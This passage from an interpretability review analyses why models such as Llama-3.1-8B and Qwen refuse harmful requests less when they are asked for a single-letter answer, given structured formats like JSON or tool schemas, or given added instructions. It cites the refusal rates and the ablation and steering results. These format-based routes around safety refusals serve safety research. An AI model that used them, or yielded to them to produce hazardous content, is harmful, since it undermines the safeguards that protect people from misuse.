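If the options and instructions add a lot to h in other directions, the cosine between h and r falls even when h · r stays the same. Reporting h · r for harmless and hazardous questions in both formats would show how much of the signal was really lost.

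### The demand for a letter

Multiple-choice questions differ from open-ended ones in that they list options and usually come with an instruction to answer with a letter. To separate the effects of these two differences, Epifantsev and colleagues kept the options and varied the instructions. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

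| Instructions | Refusal measure in Llama |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| Statement that the question is multiple choice | About 0.34–0.52 |
| Same statement plus a demand for only a letter | About 0.05 |

Demanding a letter also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Putting the instruction in the system prompt rather than the user's message made no clear difference, and three wordings had similar effects. Qwen showed the same pattern. Listing the options was therefore not enough to suppress refusal.

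This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the harmful options contributed more to GPT-4o's compliance than the demand for an explanation did. Removing that demand lowered compliance only from 31.0% to 30.0%. But Chen and colleagues kept the instruction to choose in their tests, while Epifantsev and colleagues kept the options. If compliance requires both options and an instruction to choose one, removing either would restore refusal, and both studies would be right.

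### Ablating the heads that promote the letter

If producing an answer letter competes with refusing, weakening letter production should strengthen refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how much each attention head's output directly raised the scores of the four answer letters. They then ablated the ten heads that raised them most in Llama and tested the model on other questions that it often refused in open-ended form.

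In Llama, ablating the selected heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.64 and raised the refusal measure from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the letter's probability was much harder to reduce, and the refusal measure stayed near zero. The researchers report the same failure "under the letter-forcing system prompt", so even in Llama the effect seems to depend on how the prompt demands the letter.

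Ablating the ten heads raised Llama's refusal measure about sevenfold, from 0.007 to about 0.05, but that is less than a tenth of the way to the 0.5 it reached when the prompt didn't demand a letter. In the instruction experiment, the measure was already about 0.05 with that demand, as high as after the ablation here. Whatever differed between the two experiments therefore changed the measure about as much as ablating the ten heads did.

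The result still supports competition, though perhaps only a simple kind at the very end of the network. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making letters less probable has to make something else more probable. Let a be the push toward the letters, r the push toward the refusal word and o the push toward every other word. Then

P(refusal word) = eʳ / (eᵃ + eʳ + eᵒ)

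In these invented figures, r and o are both 0 throughout:

| | Push toward letters (a) | Probability of a letter | Probability of the refusal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter demanded | 5 | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Letter demanded, heads ablated | 3 | 91% | 4.5% |
| No push toward letters | None | 0% | 50% |

The refusal probabilities are close to the three that Epifantsev and colleagues measured, even though the push toward refusal never changes. A single safety process that is outweighed by the requirement to answer with a letter could therefore produce these probabilities, without a separate mechanism for multiple choice. The weaker alignment in layer 11 suggests that the push toward refusal also shrinks in the real model.

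Epifantsev and colleagues go further and propose that the answer-selecting heads keep refusal from forming, but the ablated heads are too late in the network to support this. In the open-ended version, refusal mostly builds up before layer 25. Ablating heads in layers 24 to 31 can reveal a refusal that has already formed, but it can hardly allow one to form in earlier layers.

It's also uncertain whether the ablated model was starting to refuse at all. The researchers validated "I" as a sign of refusal only on open-ended replies, and a model that has partly lost the ability to answer with a letter might begin a sentence with "I" for other reasons. Running the same ablation on harmless multiple-choice questions would test this. If "I" became equally probable there, its rise would be weak evidence of refusal.

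### Refusal that forms but does not appear

A second experiment on Llama-3.1-8B makes it more plausible that the model can compute a refusal without expressing it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added, at layer 20, a direction associated with a compliant persona. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were incoherent rather than compliant. The direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18, so it did not simply cancel the refusal signal.

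Strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer left refusals at 2.6%, but strengthening it in layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks refusal late in the network, after the model has computed it.

Removing the persona direction in layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this adds little evidence because the researchers had added the direction in that same layer and were undoing their own intervention. Removing it in layer 22 is a better test, because layers 21 and 22 had already run with the persona in place. This restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when a random direction was removed, so the information needed for refusal had survived. However, the experiment tested a strong artificial persona rather than a format, so it shows only that such a late block is possible.

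### Room to refuse

A model can't refuse with a single letter unless one of the letters means refusal, so the lack of refusals in multiple choice may reveal little about whether the model would otherwise decline. The lack of a refusal option is probably not the whole explanation, though, because adding one made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B in Chen and colleagues' tests. Nearly all of Llama's refusals fell outside the listed options, and these made up a third of its replies.

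A lack of room to refuse therefore can't fully explain Llama's behavior in that test. But Chen and colleagues also asked for an explanation, so Llama could already write a refusal before they added the refusal option. Their questions were requests for harmful instructions, not exam questions. Repeating the test on WMDP, with the model told to answer with only a letter and given a fifth letter for refusal, would show whether the lack of room matters there.

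### Structured text in the request

Structured text can weaken refusal even when only the request is structured and the model is free to refuse in ordinary prose. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared malicious prose requests with versions that used the same words in structured formats. Llama-3.1-8B refused substantially less often when the request was in JSON, YAML, TOML or S-expressions.

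XML was an exception even though it is also rigidly structured, so structure alone does not determine the effect. A model may have seen the formats in different contexts during training, for example XML more often in documents and JSON more often in commands. That is only a guess, but it could be tested by changing how often each format appears alongside refusals.

The study also computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for structured text and for prose. Steering along this direction reduced refusals, and stronger steering reduced them more. The direction was largely perpendicular to the usual refusal and safety directions. Refusals also fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3 Medium, but some models complied with the request and others evaded it.

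Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, reached an apparently different conclusion about geometry. They gave models the same tools in two forms: a schema, which is the JSON-style description that tool-using models normally receive, and plain text. They then measured how well a refusal direction from ordinary conversation separated harmful requests from harmless ones (0.5 is chance):

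| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation without tools | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Tools described in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schema with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Rewriting the tool schema as plain text restored most of the lost separation in Llama and Mistral and about half of it in Qwen. Replacing the schema's words with invented ones made little difference, so the schema's form seems to matter more than its description of the tools. The plain-text version omitted some details, such as the type of value each tool accepts, so its content did not exactly match the schema's. A long conversation without tools scored 0.867 to 0.916, which rules out length as the main cause.

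For harmful requests in Llama, switching from plain text to a schema moved the activations against the refusal direction in every layer. This sounds incompatible with a format direction that is largely perpendicular to refusal, but both can be true. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine similarity of two random directions in such a space typically differs from zero by only

1 / √4096 ≈ 0.016

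A similarity of −0.1 would thus be about six times the typical chance value, but the angle between the directions would still be about 96 degrees, so researchers could fairly call them either opposed or nearly perpendicular. The studies also compared different things, since one put the request itself in a structured format and the other changed only the description of the tools.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the shift affects behavior. Subtracting it from Llama's activations raised refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%, which is good evidence that the shift contributes to unsafe calls. Subtracting twice as much mostly disrupted the model's output. Refusals reached only 20%, and 77.5% of the replies were malformed.

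They also had each model judge whether a request was unsafe before acting on it. Llama refused 6.2% of harmful requests when the tools were described in a schema at this stage, and 72.2% with plain text. The judgment was a one-word answer in both cases, so a model can flag harm in a very short output if one of the permitted words expresses it. But based on their figures, the share of harmless tasks Llama handled correctly fell from about 99% without this check to 86%. GPT-5.4 mini, unlike Llama, refused more often with the schema (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

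### Added instructions without a new format

Models can refuse less often even when a harmful request has neither answer options nor a special structure. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) found that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can reduce refusals in models of various types and sizes. This fits a broad version of the competition explanation, in which any extra demand on the model can make refusal less likely. Asking for a letter as the answer may be an especially strong demand of this kind.

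The study's steering results in Qwen3-1.7B only partly fit the competition account. Steering with vectors related to instructions rather than refusal restored refusals, which fits the account if the steering weakened the model's tendency to follow the added instructions. But steering with a refusal vector computed without those instructions was not enough to restore refusal when they were present. If the instructions merely outweighed refusal, a stronger push toward refusal should have worked.

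The study also found signs that the added instructions change the geometry of refusal, so the original vector may have pointed in a slightly wrong direction. Alternatively, refusal may take a different route when the prompt contains extra instructions. To tell these apart, an experimenter could compute a second refusal vector with the instructions present and test it both with and without them. If it restored refusal in both settings, the first vector was probably a poor estimate of a shared direction. If each vector worked only in its own setting, separate routes would become more likely.
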